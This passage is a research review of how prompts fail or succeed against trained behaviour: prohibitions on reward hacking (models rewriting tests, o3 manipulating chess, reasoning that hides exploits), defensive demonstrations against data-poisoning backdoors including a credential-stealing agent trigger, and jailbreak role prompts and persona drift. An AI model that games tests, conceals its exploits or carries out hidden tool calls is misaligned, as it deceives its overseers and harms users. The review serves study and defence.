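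A prohibition worked better in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, writing the answer in one file while a second file contained the test. A model could cheat by changing the numbers or by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning without a prohibition, the model cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. When the prompt forbade changes to the tests, cheating stayed below 20%.

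The two prohibitions suppressed the cheating, but they also badly hurt the puzzle-solving skill that the training was supposed to improve. The share of puzzles the model truly solved fell to zero under the stricter prohibition and settled near 40% under the milder one. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave about 78%, with almost no cheating.

It probably matters that the model could solve these puzzles without cheating. Cheating was also rare when reinforcement learning began, so an instruction that kept it rare would have left little cheating for the updates to reinforce. In Hu and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the prompts described the exploits in detail, and cheating was almost the only way to earn the main reward.

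### Commercial models

OpenAI's o3 was an early example of a commercial model that cheated despite being told not to. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR asked o3 to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its result. METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times. The model's first response contained a plan to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces these figures. The changes from the original prompt amount to at most three runs, so they don't show which wording works best.

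The same model was much more responsive in chess. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that o3 tried to manipulate the game in 72% of runs, but in only 12% when told not to cheat. The wording may also matter more than METR's results suggest. In a small replication of METR's task, published by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Telling it that it had to train its own model rather than copy the reference model made no difference, but warning it that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to three runs out of ten. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one task, and another model judged what counted as cheating.

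Later models also vary. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic report on its models, gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks, where the honest response is to report failure. The table compares these rates with o3's.

| Model and task | No prohibition | With prohibition | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, faster script ("do not cheat") | 80% | 80% | 0.0 |
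| o3, faster script ("do not reward hack") | 80% | 70% | −0.5 |
| o3, chess | 72% | 12% | −2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% | +0.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding | 37.5% | 20.0% | −0.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% | −1.4 |

The effect of a prohibition varies, even within one model. In o3 the change ranged from zero to almost 3, and in Claude Opus 4.6 the rate rose on one kind of task and fell on the other.

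Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a more regular pattern. They gave five commercial and open models three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and planted ways to cheat in files the models could read. In every model, an instruction to follow the rules lowered the cheating rate, and an explicit ban on hacking lowered it further, though never to zero. They also raised the pressure to win, at the extreme by telling the model that its existence depended on winning. This had little effect, and Claude and Gemini even cheated less. The models' developers do not say how much of the cheating comes from reinforcement learning, so these results show how well a prohibition works on a released model but not how much training it can undo.

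### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins targeted a harmless habit in a real product. OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of gremlins by 52%. Only after GPT-5.4 did OpenAI trace the habit to the reward for the Nerdy personality. That reward tended to favour answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

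OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread to answers without it. This probably happened partly because the models were trained on their own answers. The reward made creature words more common, some answers containing them became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning made the words even more common. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

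In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often, since most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins had come from Nerdy answers. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4. Removing the prompt had removed only the part of the habit that depended on it, and training had already passed the rest on to the next model.

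OpenAI then gave Codex an instruction that, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extended the ban to all other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that Nik Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that GPT-5.5's fondness for goblins was one reason for the ban. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back, which suggests that the habit was still in the weights.

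Removing the reward and filtering the training data should help later models, because these changes address the cause. But OpenAI published no figures for a model trained after these changes or for the effect of the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on answers that mentioned goblins, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". They then tested the models under more than a dozen other prompts, including a near copy of OpenAI's instruction. Averaged over these prompts, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 39.4% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 50.5%. Zhao and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the instruction, which would have been the most direct test of OpenAI's approach.

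### Why a prohibition can fail

A model might break a prohibition because it doesn't recognise that the prohibition covers what it is doing, but this is unlikely to explain much of o3's cheating. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said that its cheating did fit the user's intention.

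Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before and after training under the stricter prohibition. They asked it, for example, whether a program that ends before the tests can run obeys or violates an instruction not to reward hack. The model classified the exploits as reward hacks both before and after training. But when the question described the model itself as considering an exploit, it sometimes answered that the exploit would prevent reward hacking, and training made such answers more common.

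Misunderstanding is more plausible for Zhao and colleagues' Qwen3-4B. Their anti-hack prompt didn't mention run_tests(), and a model with four billion weights may not have recognised an empty test function as "reward hacking". *Steering RL Training* offers mixed evidence. When the model was told in the problem statement that run_tests() raises an error if any test fails, it cheated only about 21% of the time after training. But it still learned to cheat when told explicitly that defining the function would overwrite the one used for grading. Each result comes from a single run, and the explanations were present throughout training, so they may have affected how the model learned the exploit rather than how well it understood a later prohibition.

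It is also possible that the model understands the prohibition but the trained habit outweighs it. The instruction would then lower the log odds of cheating, but not enough to stop a strong habit. This fits the gradual decline that Roth and colleagues found as their instructions became stricter, and the effect of threatening o3 with disqualification. It fits Zhao and colleagues' results less well, because the cheating rate was, if anything, slightly higher under the prohibition. However, cheating was so common among wrong answers that a small effect would have been hard to see.

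Finally, the model might follow the habit without taking the prohibition into account. Nothing in Zhao and colleagues' training rewarded the model for checking the system prompt before it defined run_tests(). Every problem ended by mentioning that function, and the mention alone may have become enough to trigger the habit. That would explain why the rates were so similar under the programmer, helpful assistant and anti-hack prompts. It can't be a general explanation for o3, because an instruction not to cheat had a large effect in chess.

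Hu and colleagues found that a prohibition can also change how a model describes its cheating. When the prompt asked for reward hacking, the written reasoning of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B openly described the exploit in 98.7% of the answers that cheated. When the prompt simply forbade it, the figure was 0.0%, and the reasoning either left the exploit out or presented it as legitimate. Under the same prohibition, Gemma-3-12B's reasoning still described the exploit openly in 88.6% of the answers that cheated. Hu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model under each prompt, so the Qwen copy may have learned to conceal the exploit during training rather than doing so in response to reading the prohibition.

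Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by repeating Zhao and colleagues' run and saving copies of the model during training, for instance when 10%, 50% and 90% of all answers define run_tests(). They would then test each copy with the general prohibition, a specific one against defining that function, and an unrelated sentence as a control. If only the specific prohibition worked, the model had probably failed to understand the general one. If both prohibitions lowered the log odds of defining the function by a similar amount in every copy, the instruction had an effect, but a strong enough habit could outweigh it. If neither had any effect, even in the 10% copy, the habit operated regardless of the instruction.

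Researchers would also need to test whether the prohibition affects the original model, since training can't have weakened a prohibition that never had an effect. The original model hardly ever cheats, so they would first have to raise its cheating rate with a prompt that describes the loophole, then see whether adding the prohibition lowered the rate.

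## Demonstrations as a defence against implanted backdoors

To forbid a behaviour in a prompt, a user has to be able to describe it at least roughly. A user who suspects a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes, because the model acts normally until the trigger appears. The user can still put examples of correct answers in the prompt and hope that the model answers the next query correctly too.

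Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning training data. Suppose a company is fine-tuning a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker adds the meaningless token "cf" to some negative reviews and relabels them as positive. The wording predicts the label in the untouched reviews but is misleading in the poisoned ones, where only "cf" predicts it, so each update on the poisoned reviews strengthens the link between "cf" and "positive". The model still labels reviews without the token correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. The clean reviews may even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples that fail to plant a backdoor on their own can plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task.

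Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured how much of a backdoor's effect comes from the weights and how much from the trigger. They ran a clean and a poisoned copy of Gemma-2-9B on inputs with and without the trigger, and compared the log ratio of the attacker's label's probability to the original label's. The trigger alone raised this log ratio by at most 0.7, and poisoning alone raised it by at most 2.9. Together they raised it by 15 to 27, and at least 86.6% of that increase appeared only when both were present. A backdoor therefore needs both the trained weights and the right context, so a defender can in principle work on either.

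However, backdoors can survive safety training, as Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. People who use a model through a web service can change only the text they send.

### Correct answers before every query

Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, ran the first systematic test of demonstrations as a defence against backdoors. The defender keeps a pool of correctly labelled examples and places some of them before each query to the model. The defender doesn't have to check the pool for triggers, which could be almost anything, because an example counts as clean if its label is right.

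Mo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data of which 10% was poisoned, a high rate chosen to make the test harder. The triggers were a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence ("I watched this 3D movie"), a Biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. The model learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), tweets into four classes (Tweet Emotion) and questions into six (Trec-coarse). The defender supplied five examples per class, so each query came with 10, 20 or 30 examples, depending on the task.

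The attack success rate in the table is the percentage of triggered inputs from other classes that received the attacker's label. Each cell gives the rate with no defence, with random examples, and with random examples that include a reason for the label.

| Trigger | SST-2 | Tweet Emotion | Trec-coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.12 / 17.28 / 10.31 | 30.59 / 7.65 / 6.03 | 99.19 / 39.51 / 12.02 |
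| Sentence | 99.01 / 60.00 / 52.85 | 40.21 / 7.18 / 6.26 | 100.00 / 2.04 / 0.20 |
| Biblical style | 69.08 / 38.49 / 27.63 | 75.71 / 27.35 / 23.29 | 52.34 / 0.41 / 0.00 |
| Sentence structure | 100.00 / 55.00 / 40.46 | 90.85 / 23.75 / 23.06 | 100.00 / 5.70 / 0.20 |

The examples lowered the attack success rate in every case, and adding reasons lowered it further. Measured in log odds, the examples had a large effect even where the attack still mostly worked. On SST-2, random examples changed the log odds of success by −6.3 for the rare-word attack and −4.2 for the sentence attack, but the sentence attack still succeeded 60.00% of the time.

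Mo and colleagues compared the method with two defences that alter the query. One deletes words that look out of place, and the other translates the query into Chinese and back. Examples with reasons beat both in nine of the twelve cases. Translation did slightly better against the sentence trigger on SST-2 (50.00%) and clearly better against the structural trigger (33.77%), presumably because rewriting the sentence destroys the trigger.

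On Trec-coarse, examples with reasons cut the structural trigger's attack success from 100% to 0.20%, but they also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 97.2% to 88.6%. That loss affects every user, while only a few queries, if any, contain a trigger. On SST-2, accuracy hardly changed.

In an appendix to the study, which tests one to five examples per class, more examples gave more protection. The appendix describes the effect on clean accuracy as minimal, which doesn't quite fit another appendix, where accuracy on Trec-coarse drops from 97.2% with no examples to 93.4% with one per class and 90.0% with five. Shuffling the examples generally worked better than grouping them by class, because a model tends to favour a label that has just appeared several times in a row.

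An attacker can also hide the trigger in the instruction that accompanies the query. Mo and colleagues tested six backdoors of this kind in Flan-T5-large, a smaller model from Google, using one random demonstration per class as the defence. Attack success on Trec-coarse fell below 1% for five of the six. On SST-2 it fell to between 7.79% and 25.78%.

### Unrelated examples and plain instructions

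A defender doesn't always know which task the next query will involve, so Mo and colleagues also collected examples from 28 other tasks, taken from tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They chose among these examples with a method that estimates how much each would influence the answer. They also tried two defences without examples. In one, they prompted the model to describe the review in a sentence before labelling it. In the other, they used a second prompt to have the model check its first answer. Neither instruction mentions a trigger. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on SST-2.

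| Trigger | No defence | Film review examples | Unrelated examples | Describe first | Check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.67% | 57.35% | 75.55% | 9.65% | 23.36% |
| Sentence | 100.00% | 69.41% | 58.22% | 64.91% | 30.70% |
| Biblical style | 98.68% | 32.02% | 10.86% | 35.53% | 38.38% |
| Sentence structure | 95.18% | 45.29% | 74.78% | 24.45% | 28.18% |
| Poisoned instruction | 100.00% | 3.18% | 56.08% | 4.71% | 1.21% |

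The study's best-known figure doesn't carry over even to the next Llama model, where the rare-word attack still succeeded 57.35% of the time with film review examples, against 17.28% in Llama 2. The two instructions worked better than the examples in most rows of the table and barely affected clean accuracy. They also need no labelled data, and an operator could put the first in a system prompt.

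General appeals to good behaviour seem to help less than demonstrations. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) tested Self-Reminder, the appeal to responsibility that kept Llama 2 safe after maths training, against backdoors that remove a model's refusals. Attack success rates were 68.0% and 56.5% with the reminder and about 79% and 69% without it, though the two sets of rates may have been measured on different requests.

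*BadReasoner* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, think at needless length. The defence was a system prompt that asked for the most concise answers possible. With this prompt, a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model wrote 325 tokens on average when the trigger was present and 139 when it was absent. Without the prompt, it wrote 315 and 135. The prompt also failed to shorten ordinary answers in the other four models tested. The paper suggests that the backdoor takes precedence over the system prompt, but it seems more likely that the instruction was too weak to shorten answers even without the trigger.

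A warning about triggers might work better than a general request. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a system prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" during training kept the backdoor from appearing under neutral prompts, and prompts that mentioned no trigger were much less effective. This result is about what a model learns during training, so the same warning may not help a model that already has the backdoor.

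### Why correct examples help

It isn't obvious that the examples should work. Very few of them contain the trigger, and a model that labels reviews by sentiment except when it sees "cf" would label the rest exactly as a model without the backdoor would.

Mo and colleagues argue that the defence works because the examples help the model identify the real task, so the trigger influences it less. The change of format may also matter. Each fine-tuning input contained an instruction and a single text, whereas the defence adds 30 worked examples before the text. Behaviour learned in one format carries over only partly to another, as the experiments with safety prompts and templates showed.

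The loss of clean accuracy is evidence for this. When Mo and colleagues included demonstrations in the fine-tuning data, accuracy on Trec-coarse with five examples per class was 97.8%, compared with 90.0% when the training data had none. The change of format evidently damaged the skill the model learned in fine-tuning, and it may well have damaged the backdoor too. They don't report attack success for the model trained with demonstrations, which would have tested this well. The unrelated examples are further evidence, because they reduced the success of every attack even though a general knowledge question teaches the model nothing about film reviews. Placing neutral text of the same length before the query would show how much of the protection comes from the answers in the examples.

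#### Reasons

A common explanation for why reasons help comes from *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a backdoor as a shortcut from the trigger to the output that bypasses reasoning. If the model has to reason about the review first, the shortcut produces an answer that contradicts the text just before it, and a model trained on coherent text tends to avoid the contradiction.

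This fits the instruction to describe the review first, but it fits Mo and colleagues' examples less well. The answers in their printed demonstrations begin "This sentence is considered Negative because" and give the reason after the label. A model that copies this pattern produces the label before it writes any reason. The benefit must then come from reading the reasons in the examples, or from the changed form of the answer, since the backdoor had taught the model to produce a bare label immediately and several other words now come first.

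Simply asking the model for an explanation is a weak defence. Li and colleagues found that it exposed only about 30% of triggered inputs. However, their attacks planted the backdoor through the prompt, where the attacker can also tell the model to hide its rule.

#### Similar examples

Random examples worked better than examples resembling the query in eight of the twelve combinations of trigger and task, contrary to what Mo and colleagues expected. One likely reason is that the software measures similarity on the whole query, including the trigger. A film review containing "I watched this 3D movie" will be matched with reviews that mention 3D films, which doesn't help the model judge sentiment. Random examples also cover more of the task. Label quality may also matter. One of the two similar examples printed in the study is a complaint about a director's clichés labelled "Positive", though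 this may just be a mistake in the illustration.

Four other ways of measuring similarity did not clearly improve the results. For one of them, three of the four attack success rates match the undefended rates to two decimal places, which suggests an error in the table.

#### Triggers

The hardest trigger to counter varied by task. The sentence trigger was the most resistant on SST-2, but demonstrations almost eliminated its effect on Trec-coarse, where the rare word was the most resistant to random examples. The trigger sentence is about watching a film, which fits the film reviews in SST-2 but not the factual questions in Trec-coarse, so the model may find it easier to disregard in those questions. The tasks also differ in the number of examples, 10 for SST-2 and 30 for Trec-coarse, and because SST-2 has only two classes, every mistake on a triggered input counts as a success for the attacker.

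Backdoors may also differ inside the model. Zeng and colleagues compared attacks that change the labels of poisoned examples with attacks that leave the labels correct and add the trigger only to examples that already have the label the attacker wants. The first kind relied mostly on features that become active only when the trigger appears in a poisoned model's input. The second relied more on features the model also uses for ordinary inputs. Two defences that cut the first kind to about 16% on average left the second at around 90%, and another defence showed the reverse. Zeng and colleagues didn't test demonstrations, but their results make it less surprising that one defence works so unevenly.

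### Chat models and reasoning models

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, tested demonstrations on newer models and on tasks beyond classification. They tested four attacks on three models, using maths problems, general conversations and requests from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Demonstrations cut the average attack success rate from 96.9% to 18.7%. With demonstrations, the rate was 15.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 18.7% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and 22.4% for a DeepSeek model trained to reason.

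Fan and colleagues proposed their own defence, which changes how the model distributes its attention and reached 11.5%. Demonstrations still outperformed the four other methods that leave the weights unchanged, and no defence in the comparison reduced performance on clean inputs by less. However, demonstrations made the model about 65% slower.

*BadJudge* (2025) reports a much weaker effect in a judge, a model that grades other models' answers from 1 to 5. The backdoor made the judge give top marks to answers that contained "cf". The defender supplied five graded examples with reasons, and the test used 80 answers.

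| Strength of poisoning | Top marks without examples | Top marks with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| Intermediate | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Strongest | 93.8% | 75.0% |

Under the strongest poisoning, the examples also reduced the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers from 45% to 25%. Further fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack's success rate to 6.25%, and averaging the judge's weights with those of another model cut it to zero. In the weakest case, the judge had barely learned the backdoor, and the increase probably occurred because the examples made the judge more generous, since its average mark for these answers rose from 2.33 to 3.24.

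The evidence so far suggests that reasoning models don't resist backdoors without help, even though they examine a question at length before answering. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attack succeeded in 83.0% of cases when a small reasoning model wrote fewer than 500 tokens and in 87.0% when it wrote more than 1,500. In an illustration from *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model correctly recognises a stop sign, then changes course partway through its reasoning and gives the attacker's answer. The paper also cites backdoors that change the answer while the reasoning continues to look harmless, so demonstrations with sound reasons can't be a complete defence.

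### From labels to dispositions

In a classification task, the defender knows what a right answer looks like and there are only a few wrong ones, whereas a disposition can affect countless answers, none of which has to be obviously wrong. The most direct test of demonstrations against an implanted disposition is in Mo and colleagues' appendix on generation tasks. It uses virtual prompt injection, an attack in which a topic is the trigger and the poisoned model answers as if someone had secretly asked it to be critical. The defender supplied up to five neutral questions and answers about a related topic, written by a clean Llama 2.

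| Topic that triggers criticism | Clean model | Poisoned, no defence | Five random examples | Five similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 1.13% | 48.63% | 38.23% | 35.48% |
| OpenAI | 5.85% | 80.65% | 55.25% | 64.14% |

The figures are shares of negative answers. Random examples lowered the log odds by 0.4 for Biden and 1.2 for OpenAI, far less than the drops of 4.2 and 6.3 on film reviews. A single random example did almost as well as five (40.94% and 56.58%), so adding a few more would probably not have closed the gap.

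The Biden result may understate how well the method works. The demonstrations for that test were answers about Donald Trump, and the clean model's answers about Trump were negative 75.51% of the time. Many of the demonstrations may therefore have shown the model criticising a politician, which is what the defender wanted it to stop doing. The effect was larger in the OpenAI test, where the demonstrations were about DeepMind, a subject on which the clean model's answers were negative only 5.72% of the time.

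Fan and colleagues included virtual prompt injection among their four attacks, but they report only the average rate for demonstrations across all four. That average was 18.7%, so the rate for virtual prompt injection was at most 75%, down from about 95%, and could have been far lower. Another of the four attacks plants its backdoor with poisoned demonstrations, and correct demonstrations may counter those more directly than they counter training.

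The evidence that demonstrations work as a defence is therefore much stronger for backdoors that change a model's labels than for those that change its dispositions. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) finds that defences based on other principles also perform poorly on open-ended tasks, where the attacker has no fixed output in mind.

Some backdoors don't affect the task shown in the demonstrations. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes one that makes a model reveal its fine-tuning data in response to a separate instruction. Correctly labelled sentiment examples are unrelated to that instruction, and the paper concludes that defensive demonstrations don't apply. Attackers can also target the defender's pool of demonstrations, since poisoned demonstrations can create a backdoor of their own. *ICLShield* (2025) addresses this problem.

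Examples are even harder to choose for agents, which use software tools as well as answering in text. In *SilentCall* (2026), a date in 2026 in the system prompt triggers the backdoor. The agent then gives the user its usual answer but also makes a hidden tool call that sends out passwords or other credentials. Demonstrations that contain only questions and answers wouldn't correct this, because the compromised agent's visible behaviour already matches them. The defender would at least have to show complete records of tool calls. Ideally, those records would also contain the trigger, but the defender doesn't know what it is.

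## Prompts that work against a trained persona

A chatbot's default persona shows in almost every conversation, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until it is triggered. Post-training teaches the model to answer as a helpful, articulate and knowledgeable assistant, and much of that manner can persist when a system prompt asks for a different persona. Operators often have ordinary reasons for such prompts, such as wanting a weak pupil for trainee teachers to practise on or a medical assistant that discusses only medicine. Some developers instead train a particular character into the weights, and the model then has to stay in character when users tell it not to.

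### Amplifying the system prompt

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that is supposed to be playing a six-year-old but, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. They propose a way to strengthen the system prompt's effect without changing the prompt's wording or the model's weights.

A language model derives the probability of each possible next token from a score, using a function called softmax. Dong and colleagues compute the scores twice at each step, once with the target system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The user's message and the answer so far are the same both times. The model then chooses its next token using the scores

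z = z_target + α × (z_target − z_default)

where α is the system prompt strength. At α = 0 this is ordinary prompting. Higher values exaggerate whatever the target prompt changed.

Suppose that the model playing the child has written "It's" and that only two words could follow, "1,538" and "hot". With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Scores | "1,538" | "hot" | Log odds of "hot" | Probability of "hot" |
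|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2% |
| Child prompt (α = 0) | 4 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| Child prompt, α = 1 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 88% |
| Child prompt, α = 2 | 2 | 7 | +5 | 99% |

With only two words, the log odds are the difference between their scores. The child prompt raises the log odds of "hot" by 3, and each unit of α adds another 3.

Dong and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. At that setting, the child prompt in the example would have no visible effect, because "1,538" still has the higher score. Any α above one third would change the answer.

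They tested five open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. The table shows some of the largest gains.

| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | Amplified prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: obeying constraints such as a length limit | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 80.3% (α = 1) |
| OffTopicEval: refusing questions outside the assigned subject | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 62.8% (α = 3) |
| Prompt-Steering: shifting answers towards a persona, scored from 0 to 1 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.73 (α = 2) |
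| School maths while playing a weak student (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0% | 11.0% (α = 2) |

The typical gain on IFEval was much smaller. Dong and colleagues give an average of 5.2 points at α = 1, but their detailed results average about 3.1. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with an ordinary prompt. The Prompt-Steering gain came from amplifying a single statement about the persona. Giving Qwen-2.5-7B five unamplified statements raised its score to 0.85, so adding text to the context worked better than amplifying a short prompt.

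Amplification also magnifies a prompt's side effects. When Dong and colleagues compared the OffTopicEval prompt with the default one, Llama refused more off-topic questions, but it also accepted fewer questions on its own subject (72.5% at α = 1, down from 98.9%). Acceptance fell in all five models, although the paper's text describes it as stable. To get the result in the table, they replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. The two prompts then differed mainly in whether the assistant should refuse off-topic questions, and Llama still accepted 96.2% of the questions on its subject. However, it refused only 4.8% of off-topic questions written to trick it into answering, up from 1.4%. The same method lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate for off-topic questions to 53.4% at α = 3, compared with 65.5% with an ordinary prompt.

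The maths test is the best evidence that an ordinary prompt achieves only part of its potential effect. With ordinary prompts, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 92.5% of the problems as a strong student and only slightly fewer, 91.0%, as a weak one. At α = 1, which doubles the prompt's effect on the scores, it solved 90.0% as a strong student and 31.5% as a weak one. The ordinary weak-student prompt was evidently moving the scores in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answers. At α = 2 the strong student's accuracy also fell, to 75.5%, so some of the weak student's errors at that setting may come from general damage to the model's performance rather than from playing the role.

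A prompt that seems to have no effect may therefore be raising the score of the requested behaviour, but not enough to overtake a strong default. This could also be true of some of the prohibitions on cheating that left the cheating rate unchanged. Comparing the scores with and without the prohibition would show whether it is. Better wording can also recover part of the unused effect. Across five wordings of the same IFEval constraints, Qwen-2.5-7B scored between 56.8% and 63.8% with ordinary prompting, and between 65.0% and 68.6% at α = 1. Models also differ in how well they follow such prompts without amplification. The Olmo model, with 32 billion weights, solved only 19.0% of the maths problems when prompted to act as a weak student.

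### The Assistant Axis

Output scores show how strongly a prompt favours one word over another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the network's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a token. Unlike the weights, activations change with the context.

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. They averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it fully played each role, and separately over answers in its default persona. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of all the roles. Projecting a new answer's activations onto this direction gives a number that measures how close the model is to its default persona.

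Lu and colleagues separately computed the direction along which the roles differed most, which closely resembles the Assistant Axis. The default persona lay 3% of the range from one end, near roles such as reviewer and consultant, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other end. On the next nine directions, the default lay much closer to the middle.

When given a role near the assistant's end of the axis, the model often kept its own identity. For example, when a system prompt told Qwen that it was a debugger and the user asked its name, it still answered that it was Qwen. When Lu and colleagues shifted its activations away from the assistant's end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Where the activations lie on the axis therefore affects how fully the model takes on a role.

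Other role prompts overrode the trained persona easily. Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 combinations of a role and a harmful question from a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Each model's log odds of a harmful answer rose by somewhere between 3.7 and 7.3. The prompts describe characters who would willingly help, such as an extremist, so the results show the effect of carefully chosen roles, not typical ones.

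Distance from the default persona only roughly predicts harmful answers. In another test, the models first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful one. The position of the first answer correlated moderately with the rate of harmful second answers (between 0.39 and 0.52). Models near the assistant's end of the scale very rarely answered harmfully. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

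Lu and colleagues also held the models near their default persona by force, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers it replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto it and τ is a threshold. If the projection is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it back up to τ. They set τ near the assistant's usual position, which cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

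Capping removed much of the prompts' effect even though their text was still in the context. The remaining harmful answers suggest that role prompts also work in ways the axis doesn't capture. The axis also doesn't capture everything that training can teach. *Social Priors* (2026) applied capping to four fine-tuned copies of a model that had learned different accounts of how AI users behave. All four had moved away from the assistant's end of the axis, but capping did not change how strongly they endorsed what they had learned. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true location of the assistant persona.

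### Drift over a conversation

A model can also leave its default persona without being assigned a role. Lu and colleagues tested models without a system prompt in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the user. The tested models stayed close to their default persona during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one case, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With its activations capped, it treated the same messages as signs of serious distress.

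This movement seems to depend more on the current request than on a gradual build-up over the conversation. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Practical questions kept the models near the default, while emotional disclosures and demands that the models describe their inner experience moved them away from it.

Practical questions could even return a model to its assistant persona. In one conversation, the user first told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and Qwen gave out unethical information. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although the instruction to play the broker was still in the context. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training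 only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona, but in this conversation it also drew the model back to that persona.

A character set by a prompt tends to fade in the same way. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were series of practical requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers inserted test questions at ten points in each conversation.

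The characters became less convincing in both kinds of conversation, and this happened faster in the practical ones. Their personality scores moved away from the intended character and towards those of the same model without a character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished answers given with a character from those given without one. The characters also moved towards the default persona on safety, initially answering more harmful questions than it did but later refusing more of them. Larger models kept their characters better, but even the largest partly lost them.

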